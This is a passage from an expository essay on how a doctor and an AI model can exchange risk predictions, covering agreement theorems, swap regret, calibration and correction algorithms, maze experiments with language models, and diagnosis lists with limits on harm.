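Neither fact alone changes the odds, so the model's first estimate is 0.5, the doctor replies with 0.5, and further exchanges would change neither estimate. The average squared error is 0.25, the same as for someone who knows nothing about the patient, although the two facts together determine the outcome. This is a clinical version of the earlier two-fact parity example from *Collaborative Prediction*. Collina and colleagues credit Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis with the general point that two parties can agree without pooling their information.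 In the chained-parity task of Shi and colleagues, exchanging probabilities does pool all the information, but only because each new fact changes the risk once the earlier ones are known.

*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives a condition that rules out such cases. It proves that Bayesians who nearly agree are also nearly right if their evidence consists of substitutes, meaning roughly that each side's evidence is worth less to someone who already has the other's. The parity example doesn't meet this condition, because each side's evidence is worth nothing until the other's is known.

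It is not enough for the two sides' evidence to be substitutes before they talk. Suppose the doctor and the model can both see which of two forms of a disease a patient has, and each also has a separate finding. The two findings match in 90% of patients with one form and 10% of patients with the other, and a complication occurs when they differ. Both sides therefore put the risk at 0.1 or 0.9, depending on the form, and agree at once with a squared error of 0.09, although pooling their findings would reduce it to zero. Their evidence counts as substitutes because either side's alone lowers the error by 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09, and adding the other's would lower it by only a further 0.09. But once both know the form, they face another parity problem, in which neither finding helps without the other. Frongillo and colleagues therefore require the evidence to remain substitutes whatever the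 conversation has already revealed. A hospital could hardly check this, because the requirement covers everything that either side might observe.

### A lower target

*Collaborative Prediction* instead compares the exchange with the best rule in a chosen class. The main example is the class of linear rules, which clinicians know as risk scores. These assign points for things like age, a blood value and a bedside finding, then add them up. The joint class contains scores that use both the model's data and the doctor's findings. Each side also has its own class of scores that use only its own evidence.

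Ordinary regret, which the paper calls external regret, is the total squared error of the stated predictions minus that of the best single rule in the class, chosen in hindsight. Swap regret makes this comparison separately for each stated number, so one rule can compete on the days when the doctor said 0.3 and another on the days when the doctor said 0.7. The condition on the doctor goes further and makes the comparison within each cell, where the model has just stated v′ and the doctor has replied v. The doctor has no conversation swap regret if, in every cell and for every rule h in the doctor's class,

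Σ (v − y)² ≤ Σ (h(x) − y)²,

where x is the doctor's own evidence and the sums run over the days in the cell. The model must meet the same condition with rules that use its own data.

Suppose the doctor replies 0.5 in a cell of 100 patients, 50 of whom had a complication, so the reply is calibrated. Of the 50 patients with a tender abdomen, 30 had a complication, compared with 20 of the other 50. A rule that gave 0.6 to the patients with a tender abdomen and 0.4 to the rest would have had an average squared error of 0.24 instead of 0.25, so the doctor has swap regret. The condition therefore requires the doctor's replies to already use any information from the examination that a rule in the class could use to reduce this error.

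### From each side's evidence to both

Swap regret compares each side only with rules that use its own evidence. A weak-learning condition connects these rules to the joint ones. It requires that, in any population of patients where some joint rule beats the best constant prediction by γ in squared error, at least one side has a rule of its own that beats the constant by at least w(γ). The function w is increasing, and w(γ) can be much smaller than γ but must be positive whenever γ is. In the parity example, a joint rule that multiplies the two facts can beat the constant by 0.25, but neither side's own rules beat it at all, so a joint class that includes such products fails the condition.

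If neither the doctor nor the model has swap regret and weak learning holds, the predictions they agree on are, over all days, at least as accurate as the best joint rule. On the days when they agreed on 0.3, for example, having no swap regret means that 0.3 is the average outcome and so the best constant prediction. If a joint rule did better on those days, then by weak learning the doctor or the model could also do better with a rule that uses only their own evidence, and that side would have swap regret. The same argument applies to every other number they agree on.

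Linear rules satisfy weak learning because a joint score is the sum of the doctor's points and the model's points. If the sum tracks the outcome, at least one of the two parts must track it too, and that side can use a scaled-down version of its part alone. Collina and colleagues prove that this gives

w(γ) = γ²/(16C²),

where C, which must be at least 1/2, limits how far each side's points can move the prediction. With C = 1/2, a joint advantage of 0.04 guarantees one side an advantage of only 0.0004.

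The limit C is necessary. Two readings can share a large disturbance, and subtracting one reading from the other can remove it and leave a small signal that predicts the outcome perfectly. If the disturbance is ten times as large as the signal, the better side's best linear rule removes only 1/101 of the squared error, and this fraction shrinks towards zero as the disturbance grows. The joint rule then needs ever larger weights to magnify the difference between the readings.

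This argument doesn't depend on a prior. Collina and colleagues also extend the result to a single conversation between two Bayesians who share a correct prior. Whatever that prior is, a long enough conversation brings them about as close to the truth as the best bounded linear rule on their pooled evidence. This guarantee holds in the parity example but doesn't help, because the best linear rule there predicts 0.5 for everyone.

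### Rounds needed, and a simpler check

Unlike in the earlier protocol, the two sides keep talking for a fixed number of rounds K, even after they agree. If they stopped at agreement, the final predictions would come from different rounds, perhaps round 2 for one patient and round 6 for another. Predictions collected this way may have swap regret even if each round has none. With a fixed K, at least one round has most of its predictions close to those of the round before. The argument about agreed numbers applies to that round, and the squared error can't rise much afterwards.

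For Bayesians and linear rules, the bound on the shortfall from the best joint rule shrinks like K to the power −1/6, where K is the number of rounds, so halving it takes 64 times as many rounds. Always predicting 0.5 already guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.25. With the constants in the proof and C = 1/2, the bound drops below 0.25 only after 2³² rounds, or about four billion. Several steps in the proof are loose, and some problems need only two rounds, but the bound gives no useful guarantee for a conversation of realistic length.

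The argument about a single agreed number is more useful in practice. A hospital can collect the cases that ended on 0.3 and test separately whether the recorded examination findings and the model's data still help predict which patients had a complication. If neither helps at all, no bounded risk score that combines them would have done better on those cases. The test can't include impressions the doctor never wrote down, and it could easily miss a one-sided advantage of 0.0004, even though the joint advantage may then be 0.04.

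### How much more this asks of the doctor

The new condition rules out copying the model whenever the examination could have improved the number. It is also harder to meet for a doctor who does use the examination. If the doctor and the model each have ten possible numbers, calibration means getting one average right in each of 100 cells. If the doctor's rules also weigh five findings, the doctor has to get six quantities right in each cell, or 600 per round.

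The right weights can differ from cell to cell. A tender abdomen may matter a lot after the model states 0.5 and hardly at all after it states 0.1. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) notes that such conditions force the parties to learn more complicated, non-linear rules even when the goal is only to match the best linear one. It studies a setting where each party learns only once and passes its predictions on.

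A Bayesian with a correct prior meets the condition on average for any class of rules, without having to learn the weights from outcomes. People may fail it even against a rule that always gives the same estimate. In the face-judging experiment by Kovach and colleagues, the median participant's first estimates did worse than answering 0.5 every time would have.

The demand can, however, be matched to the doctor. If the doctor's class contains only constants, the doctor only has to satisfy conversation calibration, and the joint class reduces to rules on the model's data. The exchange is then guaranteed to do about as well as the best of those rules in the long run. A merely calibrated doctor therefore does no harm by this standard, but the guarantee doesn't include any benefit from the examination. If the doctor also weighs a finding correctly in every cell, the exchange can compete with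 a joint score that includes that finding.

### Whether a weaker requirement would do

Collina and colleagues show that combining each side's best standalone prediction with a formula, instead of having a conversation, can fail even when every relevant rule is linear. In a clinical version of their example, a blood reading rises by one step if a complication is coming and by another if the patient is dehydrated. Each is true of half of all patients, independently of the other. The model receives the reading, and the examination shows whether the patient is dehydrated.

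A top reading means a complication is certain and a bottom reading rules one out, but half of all patients have a middle reading, for which the model can only predict 0.5. Without the model, the doctor predicts 0.5 for everyone, so no formula that combines the two predictions can reduce the squared error below 0.125. (The published proof gives half the correct value for this error, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) If they exchange predictions, a doctor who hears 0.5 can infer that the patient has a middle reading. Dehydration would explain that reading, so the doctor can correctly predict in round 2 that a dehydrated patient will have no complication and that any other patient with a middle reading will have one.

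Knowing whether the patient is dehydrated doesn't help the doctor on its own, but it becomes valuable once the doctor sees the model's output. The two sides' pieces of evidence are therefore not substitutes, yet the exchange still pools all of them. Collina and colleagues prove that weak learning is a strictly less demanding condition than a version of the substitutes condition defined for classes of rules.

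Their argument does depend on weak learning. If the classes don't satisfy this condition for any w, then in some population a joint rule beats the best constant prediction but none of either side's own rules do. Both sides can then predict that constant forever with no swap regret, as in the parity example. This is a worst-case result, so a hospital with a more favorable patient population might still do well.

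Ordinary regret is too weak to replace swap regret. Suppose that complications occur in exactly those patients who have both the gene variant and the sign. The model's best prediction is 0.5 for patients with the variant and 0 for the rest, which has a squared error of 0.125. A doctor who copies these predictions has no ordinary regret, because the best rule based on the sign alone also has an error of 0.125. But a linear prediction that uses both facts has an error of only 0.0625. The doctor does have swap regret, because on the days when the doctor said 0.5, the sign alone determined the outcome.

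### Combining calibrated predictions by formula

The case against fixed formulas is even stronger when the aim is to get as many yes-or-no decisions right as possible. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study deterministic formulas that turn calibrated probabilities from two or more parties into a yes or a no. They prove that any such formula that is never less accurate than the least accurate party must essentially always follow the same party, except when another party's prediction is exactly 0 or 1.

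The proof takes a formula that sometimes overrules each party and constructs patients for whom overruling is a mistake. For averaging, it constructs the following 24 patients, where a prediction above 0.5 counts as a "yes".

| Patients | Complication? | Model alone | Doctor alone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| 7 | yes | 0.7 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 2 | yes | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
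| 3 | no | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| 7 | yes | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 2 | yes | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |

The model and the doctor are both perfectly calibrated. For example, the model gives ten patients a 0.7 probability of a complication, and seven of them have one. The model and the doctor each make the right call for 19 patients, but averaging their probabilities gets only 18 right. Following the model except when the doctor is certain gets 21 right. This exception doesn't extend to a doctor who is 95% sure, because when the model disagrees, the doctor may be right far less than 95% of the time.

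Averaging lowers the squared error in this example from 0.138 for either side alone to 0.104. Peng and colleagues note that averaging never has a higher squared error than the less accurate party. A hospital that judged averaging by squared error would therefore adopt it and make more wrong calls.

A doctor and a model can get all 24 patients right by exchanging predictions. When the model states 0.7 and the examination alone suggests 0.4, a doctor who has seen enough such cases knows that none had a complication, and replies 0. The theorem doesn't apply to this doctor, who uses past outcomes for that combination of predictions. Peng and colleagues find that methods with guarantees rely either on this kind of knowledge, learned from outcomes, or on independent predictions, which nobody can ensure between a person and a model. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also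 finds that gains depend on how human and model errors correlate. On real forecasting benchmarks, current models did not meet the conditions it derives, and prompts meant to make their errors offset human errors had limited effect.

The reply of 0 also lies outside the range from 0.4 to 0.7. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proves that for yes-or-no outcomes, a rule that always stays between the two predictions can't beat the better one in any single case. This standard is strict because nobody knows in advance which prediction will be better. Averaging the predictions can still beat both sides over many cases.

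### Agreeing on an action

Collina and colleagues extend their result to recommended actions. They require that, for each pair of latest recommendations, the speaker's recommendations earned at least as much utility as any policy in the speaker's class would have earned using the speaker's own evidence. If a matching weak-learning condition also holds, the final actions do about as well as the best joint policy in the comparison class.

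Without such conditions, agreed actions can be very poor. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* proves this with a problem that generalises the parity example. Suppose there are ten treatments, numbered 0 to 9. The model's data and the doctor's examination each yield a digit, with all digits equally likely, and the right treatment is the last digit of their sum. Either digit alone leaves all ten treatments equally likely to be right. If treatment 0 is very slightly more valuable than the others when it is right, the model and the doctor both recommend it at once, never change their recommendation, and are right for 10% of patients. If the model had reported its digit, which takes four bits, the doctor would have been right every time.

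For problems that need little communication, there is also a positive result about lasting agreement, which the two sides reach when no further recommendation could reveal anything new. If utilities are never negative and some conversation of b bits would give an expected utility of α, lasting agreement between two Bayesians gives at least α/2^(b/2). This is 71% of α for one bit, 50% for two, and about 6% for eight. Even the two-bit guarantee is modest, because in a choice between operating and waiting, always doing whichever is better on average already gives at least half the expected utility of the best conversation.

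Lasting agreement can also take far longer to reach than a first agreement. Suppose the model and the doctor each grade a tumour from 1 to 100. Their grades never differ by more than one and are equal for 48% of patients, and the right treatment depends on whether they are equal. Unless its own grade is 1 or 100, each side thinks the grades probably differ. Both sides therefore usually recommend the treatment for unequal grades from the start, and if they stop there, they are wrong for nearly half of the patients. If they continue, each time they repeat this recommendation they rule out only the grades at the two ends of the remaining scale, so they need an average of about 25 statements each to find the right treatment. They could find it immediately by telling each other whether their grades are odd or even.

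The paper therefore proposes a different kind of conversation, in which each side answers its own fixed list of yes-or-no questions about its observations, and whoever decides picks the best action given the answers. An algorithm works out the questions. Their number doesn't depend on how many observations are possible, but it can grow exponentially with the length of the shortest useful conversation. The paper also proves that any problem satisfying its version of weak learning has a short conversation that does well. The converse is false, because the parity example doesn't satisfy that condition but one bit from the model would solve it.

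This requires less of the doctor than any exchange of predictions, because the doctor has to answer questions about the examination truthfully but never has to state or revise a probability. However, the algorithm requires figures for how often each combination of data and findings occurs and how well each action works in each case. A hospital is unlikely to have those figures for a finding such as how a patient reacts to touch.

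## What the model can secure when the human falls short

Every guarantee so far depends on the doctor meeting some condition, and the experiments suggest that many people won't. The hospital has far more control over the model. It can keep the model calibrated whichever doctor uses it, and correct the doctor's numbers before the model uses them. Even without assuming anything about the doctor, it can limit how often the model's advice leaves out the right answer.

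### A model that stays calibrated with any partner

Collina and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps the model conversation-calibrated whatever the doctor says and whatever happens to the patients. In round 1, the algorithm outputs the prediction of any existing model. From round 3 on, it groups cases by round and the bucket containing the doctor's last number. It runs a separate forecasting procedure in each group, which learns only from that group's outcomes.

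The procedure divides the scale from 0 to 1 into evenly spaced points and keeps a running bias for each, which is the total by which the predictions counted there have exceeded the outcomes. The bias at 0 can never be positive and the bias at 1 can never be negative, so there must be two neighbouring points where the lower has a bias of zero or less and the upper a bias of zero or more. The procedure predicts either one. If the patient has a complication, it counts the case at the upper point, which lowers that point's bias. Otherwise it counts the case at the lower point, which raises that point's bias. No bias can therefore go beyond 1 in either direction, and with about √n points for n cases, the sizes of the biases add up to at most √n + 1. Counting a case at the neighbouring point shifts its prediction by at most 1/√n, which adds at most √n over all n cases, so the total distance to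 calibration is at most 2√n + 1.

This limits the damage a badly calibrated doctor can do. The algebra for a single cell requires only the current speaker to be calibrated. So even if the doctor is stubborn, inconsistent or guessing, the average squared error of the model's reply is no higher than that of the doctor's last number, apart from an allowance for bucket width and remaining miscalibration.

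After a million cases, with buckets 0.01 wide, the worst-case allowance is about 0.07, which is more than the 0.05 that the two sides could gain in the ten-patient log. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 340 million cases. But these figures hold even if an adversary picks the outcomes. If the mix of patients is stable and the doctor uses only about ten different numbers, a year's 5,000 patients give about 500 cases per number, and chance error in the ten complication rates adds only about 0.0005.

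A more serious weakness is that the guarantee compares the model's reply with the doctor's last number, not with the model's own first prediction. From round 3 on, the algorithm uses only the doctor's number and past outcomes, not the patient's data. Suppose a doctor had replied 0.4 for all ten patients in the log. Since 40% of them had a complication, the algorithm would learn to answer 0.4 too, and the exchange would end with a squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.20 for the model's first predictions.

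To avoid this, the hospital can group cases that have the same first number from the model and the same reply from the doctor, then use each group's average outcome as the model's round-3 number. Both earlier numbers are constant within a group, and no constant has a lower squared error there than the average outcome. So whatever the doctor does, the round-3 number is at least as accurate as either earlier number, apart from the error in learning the averages.

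With the doctor who always says 0.4, the model would return to its own estimates of 0.2 and 0.6. Doctor A, who ignored the model and replied 0.5 or 0, would become useful. The model would learn that a reply of 0.5 means a probability of 0.25 when its own estimate was 0.2, and 0.75 when it was 0.6. The squared error would fall from 0.20 to 0.15, as low as with Doctor B. However, the model and the doctor can each give ten different numbers, which divides the patients into 100 groups of about 50 a year and raises the chance error to about 0.005.

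None of this guarantees that the doctor and the model will agree. The doctor who always says 0.4 stays 0.2 away from the model in every round, and each reply restores the squared error that the model has just removed. A hospital that can't be sure its doctors update rationally should therefore fix the number of rounds in advance and end with the model's estimate. The hospital then gets a more accurate number, though the doctor may not believe it.

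### Correcting the doctor's numbers

Shi and colleagues study the same kind of correction more generally. Their formula for a distorted reply appeared earlier as a check on individual doctors. It has a confidence factor c, which is above 1 for an overconfident doctor and below 1 for an underconfident one, and a pull λ toward v′, the other side's last number. If c is above zero, the formula can be solved for p, the probability the evidence warrants:

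p = 0.5 + [(reply − 0.5) − λ(v′ − 0.5)] / c.

With c = 0.8 and λ = 0.2, a doctor's reply of 0.54 means 0.5 if the model had just reported 0.7, but 0.6 if it had reported 0.3. Correcting the reply without using the model's report is therefore enough only if the doctor doesn't lean toward the model.

Without knowing c or λ, the hospital can train a predictor on past exchanges to estimate the outcome from the last two numbers, scoring it by squared error or any other measure on which the true probability does best. Shi and colleagues prove that this predictor recovers p exactly in their chained-parity task, given unlimited data and an undistorted previous message. The distortion can take any invertible form, meaning that after any given number from the model, different values of p always lead to different replies.

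Part of this result holds well beyond the chained task. A predictor trained on the last two numbers learns to be right on average given those numbers, so the corrected replies are conversation calibrated for any doctor. But they don't always recover p. Suppose the evidence warrants 0.85 for half of a group of patients and 0.55 for the other half, and the doctor says 0.7 for all of them. The correction can only return the average, 0.7, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate the two kinds of patient. Correction also can't help when the doctor just repeats the model's number, because c is then zero.

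Inconsistency causes a milder loss of the same kind. A doctor may say 0.7 on Monday for a patient to whom they would have given 0.6 on Friday. The correction then gives the average outcome over all the patients who might have received 0.7, so some of the doctor's evidence is lost, but not all of it.

If the software passes on only corrected replies, both speakers are conversation calibrated and the agreement theorem applies. But the agreement is between the model and the corrected numbers. When the model predicts a risk of 0.2 and Doctor A replies 0.5, the correction changes the reply to 0.25, which is within ε = 0.1 of the model's prediction, so the exchange ends. Doctor A still believes the risk is 0.5. If Doctor A operates only when the risk is below 0.30, the doctor will wait, even though the agreed number is below that threshold.

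The hospital also has to fit the corrections one round at a time. The doctor's reply in round 4 depends on the model's number in round 3, which depends on the corrected reply from round 2. So the hospital can't use records from before the first correction to fit the second.

### Tests in mazes

Shi and colleagues tested the correction on mazes, with machines on both sides. Each maze was a 6 × 6 grid with one correct path from the top left to the bottom right, and each side saw a different half of the squares. The two sides exchanged four rounds of messages about each move and succeeded only if they got every move right.

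The first tests used small neural networks trained for the task. Their success had fallen from round to round after the researchers distorted their messages, and corrections restored it in the pattern the theory predicts. When only the messages' confidence was miscalibrated, a correction based on the current message restored a substantial part of the lost success. When each message also leaned toward the previous one, a correction based on both messages restored nearly all of it.

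The second tests used four older OpenAI language models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4. Each attempted 30 mazes ten times, with corrections fitted on 100 other mazes. For three of the four, exchanging probabilities worked no better than exchanging proposed moves. Correcting the probabilities at least doubled every model's average success rate at round 4, but the rates were still far below those of the trained networks.

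Much of this gain may have little to do with the conversation. Because the goal was at the bottom right, the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues compared the correction with a crude rule that applied only when a model favoured up or left, and assigned a 50% probability each to down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule worked about as well as the correction. For GPT-5, the correction did slightly better after several rounds.

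A hospital where 97% of operations go well could make the same mistake. A correction that lowered every high estimate would look impressive, even if the doctors' replies added nothing. A fairer test would compare the correction that uses the doctors' replies with one fitted to the model's estimates alone. Any further improvement would have to come from the doctors.

Another possible remedy is for the two sides to share their full reasoning. When Shi and colleagues tested this with two language models, success at solving mazes fell close to zero, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it could see the whole map. Doctors may use long explanations better than these models did, but the result is a reason not to assume that a longer message can replace a calibrated number.

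### Fitting the model's confidence to the person's

The hospital can change the number the doctor sees, since correcting the doctor's own number doesn't change what the doctor thinks. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) builds on an argument by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez that even a rational person can make only limited use of an AI's confidence if it is poorly aligned with their own. Roughly, the two are aligned if the outcome is more likely when both the person and the AI consider it more likely.

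An AI can be well calibrated without being aligned. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.6 risk of a complication, and the doctor's own estimate is 0.3 for half of them and 0.7 for the other half. If 80% of the first half and 40% of the second have a complication, the model's 0.6 is right on average. But a doctor who worries more when both estimates are high will worry more about the second half, who have fewer complications.

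The remedy is multicalibration, which here means that the model's predictions must be right on average at each level of the doctor's confidence. In the example, the model would have to predict 0.8 for the first half and 0.4 for the second. This is the condition that conversation calibration places on the model when the doctor speaks first.

The study tested this with 703 people who played an online card game with an AI whose alignment could be varied. Closer alignment went with better results, and multicalibrating the AI's confidence to the participants' confidence improved both alignment and results. Unlike the maze experiments, this study tested people, but it used a simple game with a single piece of advice. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) adds a theoretical benefit for yes-or-no outcomes. Perfect alignment makes it possible to learn more efficiently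 how best to use the two confidences, which matters because the methods above need so many cases.

However, *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgments moves toward the confidence the AI displays. When this made their calibration worse, it was mostly because they became more overconfident. They then adopted fewer of the AI's correct predictions and made more errors. So an adjustment fitted to doctors' confidence before they used the model may become inaccurate as they use the model, and the hospital would have to keep refitting it.

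The claim in the title of *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) implies that the most accurate display isn't always the best for teaching people to judge their own accuracy. A hospital that wants better-calibrated doctors next year might then need a different display than a hospital that wants the best decisions today.

### Lists with limits on harm

The methods described so far require the doctor to state a number. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) requires only a list of possible answers, such as diagnoses, and makes no assumption about how the doctor compiles the list or reacts to advice.

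The idea comes from a single-round version in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), where the person proposes a list of possible answers and the AI returns a revised one. The AI must rarely remove the right answer if the person listed it, an error the paper calls "counterfactual harm". It must also add the right answer reasonably often when the person left it out, which the paper calls complementarity.

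The 2025 paper proves that a rule with two cut-offs produces the shortest lists that meet both requirements. The AI keeps an answer from the person's list if its probability is above one cut-off, and adds an answer from outside the list if its probability is above the other. For example, with cut-offs of 0.02 for keeping and 0.30 for adding, the AI would keep a diagnosis the doctor had listed at a probability of 0.05, but wouldn't add a new one at 0.15.

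The table shows how often the lists contained the right answer and their average length. The first two rows use people's labels for blurred photographs. In the other two, the "human" list comes from a rule-based diagnostic system.

| Task and AI | Human list | Combined list | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, one human answer | 72%, 1.00 answers | 88%, 1.36 answers | 88%, 1.48 answers |
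| Photographs, two human answers | 80%, 2.00 answers | 90%, 1.49 answers | 91%, 1.65 answers |
| Diagnosis with GPT-5 | 71%, 1.00 answers | 91%, 1.59 answers | 91%, 1.76 answers |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4o | 71%, 1.00 answers | 90%, 2.84 answers | 88%, 4.64 answers |

The combined lists were about as accurate as the AI's own but shorter, so the human lists contributed something even when the AI was much better. But nobody in these tests saw the AI's list and reacted to it.

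### Keeping the limits over several rounds

In the 2026 version, the doctor and the model exchange lists and free text for as many rounds as the doctor wants. The hospital decides what counts as an error. In the experiments, a harm error occurred if in any round the right answer was on the human's list but not on the AI's, and a miss occurred if it was on neither list at the end. A more lenient hospital could count harm only when the doctor had listed the right answer two rounds in a row.

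The model includes an answer if one minus its probability is at most a certain threshold, with one threshold for answers on the doctor's list and another for the rest. After each case, once the right answer is known, the algorithm updates both:

new threshold = old threshold + step × (error − limit),

where "error" is 1 if that kind of error occurred and 0 otherwise, and "limit" is the share of cases in which the hospital will tolerate it. If the result is negative, the new threshold is 0.

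Suppose the step is 0.1 and the limit on harm is 5%. Each harm error raises the threshold by 0.095, and each case without one lowers it by 0.005. Once the threshold reaches 1, the model keeps everything on the doctor's list, so no harm error can occur. The threshold can therefore never exceed 1.1. This means there can be at most 11 harm errors beyond the permitted 5%, however long the hospital runs the system. After 1,000 cases, at most 6.1% can have had harm errors. The same argument applies to misses.

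A thousand cases is about ten weeks of one doctor's work, whereas the worst-case guarantee for exchanging probabilities needed billions of cases or more. The limits also hold if the doctor's habits change because of the model, but they guarantee much less.

The requirements don't limit the length of the lists, so a model with no predictive ability could meet them by listing almost everything. If the question is whether an operation will go wrong, a list containing both "yes" and "no" always includes the right answer but doesn't help. The approach is therefore better suited to choosing among many diagnoses than to estimating a single risk.

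The 2026 limits are also averages over all cases. If the doctor's final list contains the right diagnosis 90% of the time, a 10% limit on misses is met even if the model never supplies a missing diagnosis. The 2025 version is stricter because it applies the limit on misses only to cases where the human's list was wrong.

### From the model's list to the human's answer

The limits apply to the model's list, so the doctor can still drop a correct diagnosis that the model kept. Noorani and colleagues tested whether better lists lead to better final answers, first in a simulation and then with people.

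In the simulation, one language model played a physician who knew a patient's age, sex and first symptoms, and another played an assistant with further clinical evidence. The physician kept a list of two diagnoses and could continue for up to six rounds. The error rates settled near their limits. With a looser limit on harm, the simulated physician more often gave up a correct first diagnosis, and with a stricter limit on misses, it more often found a correct diagnosis it had lacked. But the simulated physician's instructions included "DO NOT stubbornly repeat your previous answer". Many real doctors might repeat theirs, so the simulation is weak evidence about them.

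In the human study, 50 participants each completed 20 trials. They saw an image full of shapes for one second and guessed how many of one kind it contained, giving a range of three consecutive numbers. An AI that had received a degraded version of the image then offered its own list. Participants saw the image again for half a second, revised their range, saw a second list from the AI and gave a final range.

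Under the strictest settings (limits of 5% on harm and 50% on misses), participants whose first range contained the right number abandoned it in 35.3% of trials with a harm error and 5.1% of trials without one. Under a looser harm limit of 30%, participants whose first range was wrong ended up with the right number in 35.8% of trials where the AI's list contained it and 6.4% where it didn't.

These gaps probably overstate the effect of the lists. The AI was more likely to err on difficult images, where people may also have been more likely to change a right answer without the AI's help. The comparison between settings is more convincing, because the researchers assigned participants to them at random. Participants abandoned more right answers when the harm limit was looser, and when the limit on misses was stricter, they found more of the right answers they had initially lacked. With only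 about 17 people per setting, the size of these effects is uncertain.

Even if a hospital guarantees that the right diagnosis appears on the screen, it can't guarantee that the doctor will choose it. When the list contained an answer that participants lacked, nearly two-thirds of them failed to adopt it. Similarly, most people in the face experiment kept their own view when the AI disagreed.

### Whether agreement is the right goal

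Noorani and colleagues also argue that agreement is the wrong goal. In their view, agreement protocols treat the human and the AI as equals, although only the human is accountable for the decision and can choose whether to consult the AI and when to stop. A good exchange should preserve what the human gets right and supply what the human misses, whether or not the two agree.

The point about preserving right answers is a strong one, because the agreement theorem guarantees only a lower average squared error. An exchange that corrected twenty wrong judgments and spoiled ten right ones could satisfy the theorem, but the ten patients affected, and the doctor responsible for them, might not consider it an improvement.

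The agreement theorists don't seem to have replied directly to the objection. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* shares three authors with the maze paper, which doesn't cite it. But their original framework answers part of the objection. Under that framework, an exchange succeeds if the predictions improve on both sides' first ones, and agreement mainly determines when the exchange stops. Each side decides for itself whether it agrees. The human and the model aren't equals when they exchange recommended actions, because both try to maximise the human's utility.

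The framework does treat the human and the model alike in requiring both to be calibrated. The objection is strongest here, because a hospital can impose calibration on the model but not on the doctor.

The hospital can also measure harm without giving up the exchange of numbers. It could ask a sample of doctors to record a decision before they see the model's first prediction, then count how often right decisions became wrong and wrong ones became right. If many right decisions became wrong, the hospital would have a reason to change the exchange even if the average squared error had fallen.
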